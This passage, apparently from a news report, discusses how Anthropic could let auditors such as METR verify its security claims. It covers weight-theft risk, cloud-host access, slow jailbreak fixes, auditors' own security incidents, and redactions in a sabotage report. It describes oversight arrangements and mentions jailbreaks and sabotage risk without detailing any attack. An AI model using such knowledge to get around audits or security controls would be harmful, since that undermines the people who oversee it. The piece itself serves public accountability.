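The argument is sound for a list of unpatched weaknesses or a map of the systems that hold the weights. It is much weaker for some of the facts critics have asked about, which Anthropic could publish without describing any of its controls. A thief would learn almost nothing useful from the date on which Anthropic found that it could not clear Claude Opus 4, or from the number of jailbreaks that took more than a month to fix. An approximate count of the employees outside the security standard would help only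 slightly more.

Critics such as Greenblatt respond that an auditor can see the details that do need to be kept from the public. The auditor could examine the controls, talk to the people who run them and report whether the controls met the standard, without explaining how to defeat them. Anthropic now makes much the same argument. It says it cannot share everything publicly, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

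Security claims are harder to check when a developer uses cloud hosts. Habryka asked whether a technician at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could copy Claude's weights, and Clinton had said he could not discuss specific partnerships. An auditor could answer yes or no without naming the host or describing the method. But the hosts own the data centres, so the auditor would probably need access from them as well as from Anthropic.

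Auditors can also leak secrets or have them stolen. METR disclosed two of its own security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Anthropic's arrangement reduces the risk by requiring evaluators to use company hardware and not share their work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. The risk is a good reason to limit the number of auditors and the information they take away, but not to exclude auditors altogether.

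Commercial secrecy may be the more persistent obstacle. Anthropic cited intellectual property for four of the five redactions in its sabotage report and public safety for the other. METR thought all five were broadly reasonable, though it would have published part of one. A report on security would probably need more redactions for safety. But a person familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR because evaluators may also work with its competitors, and says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. METR's right to object in public is most useful in these cases, because it can tell readers when a developer is withholding information relevant to the risk as a trade secret.
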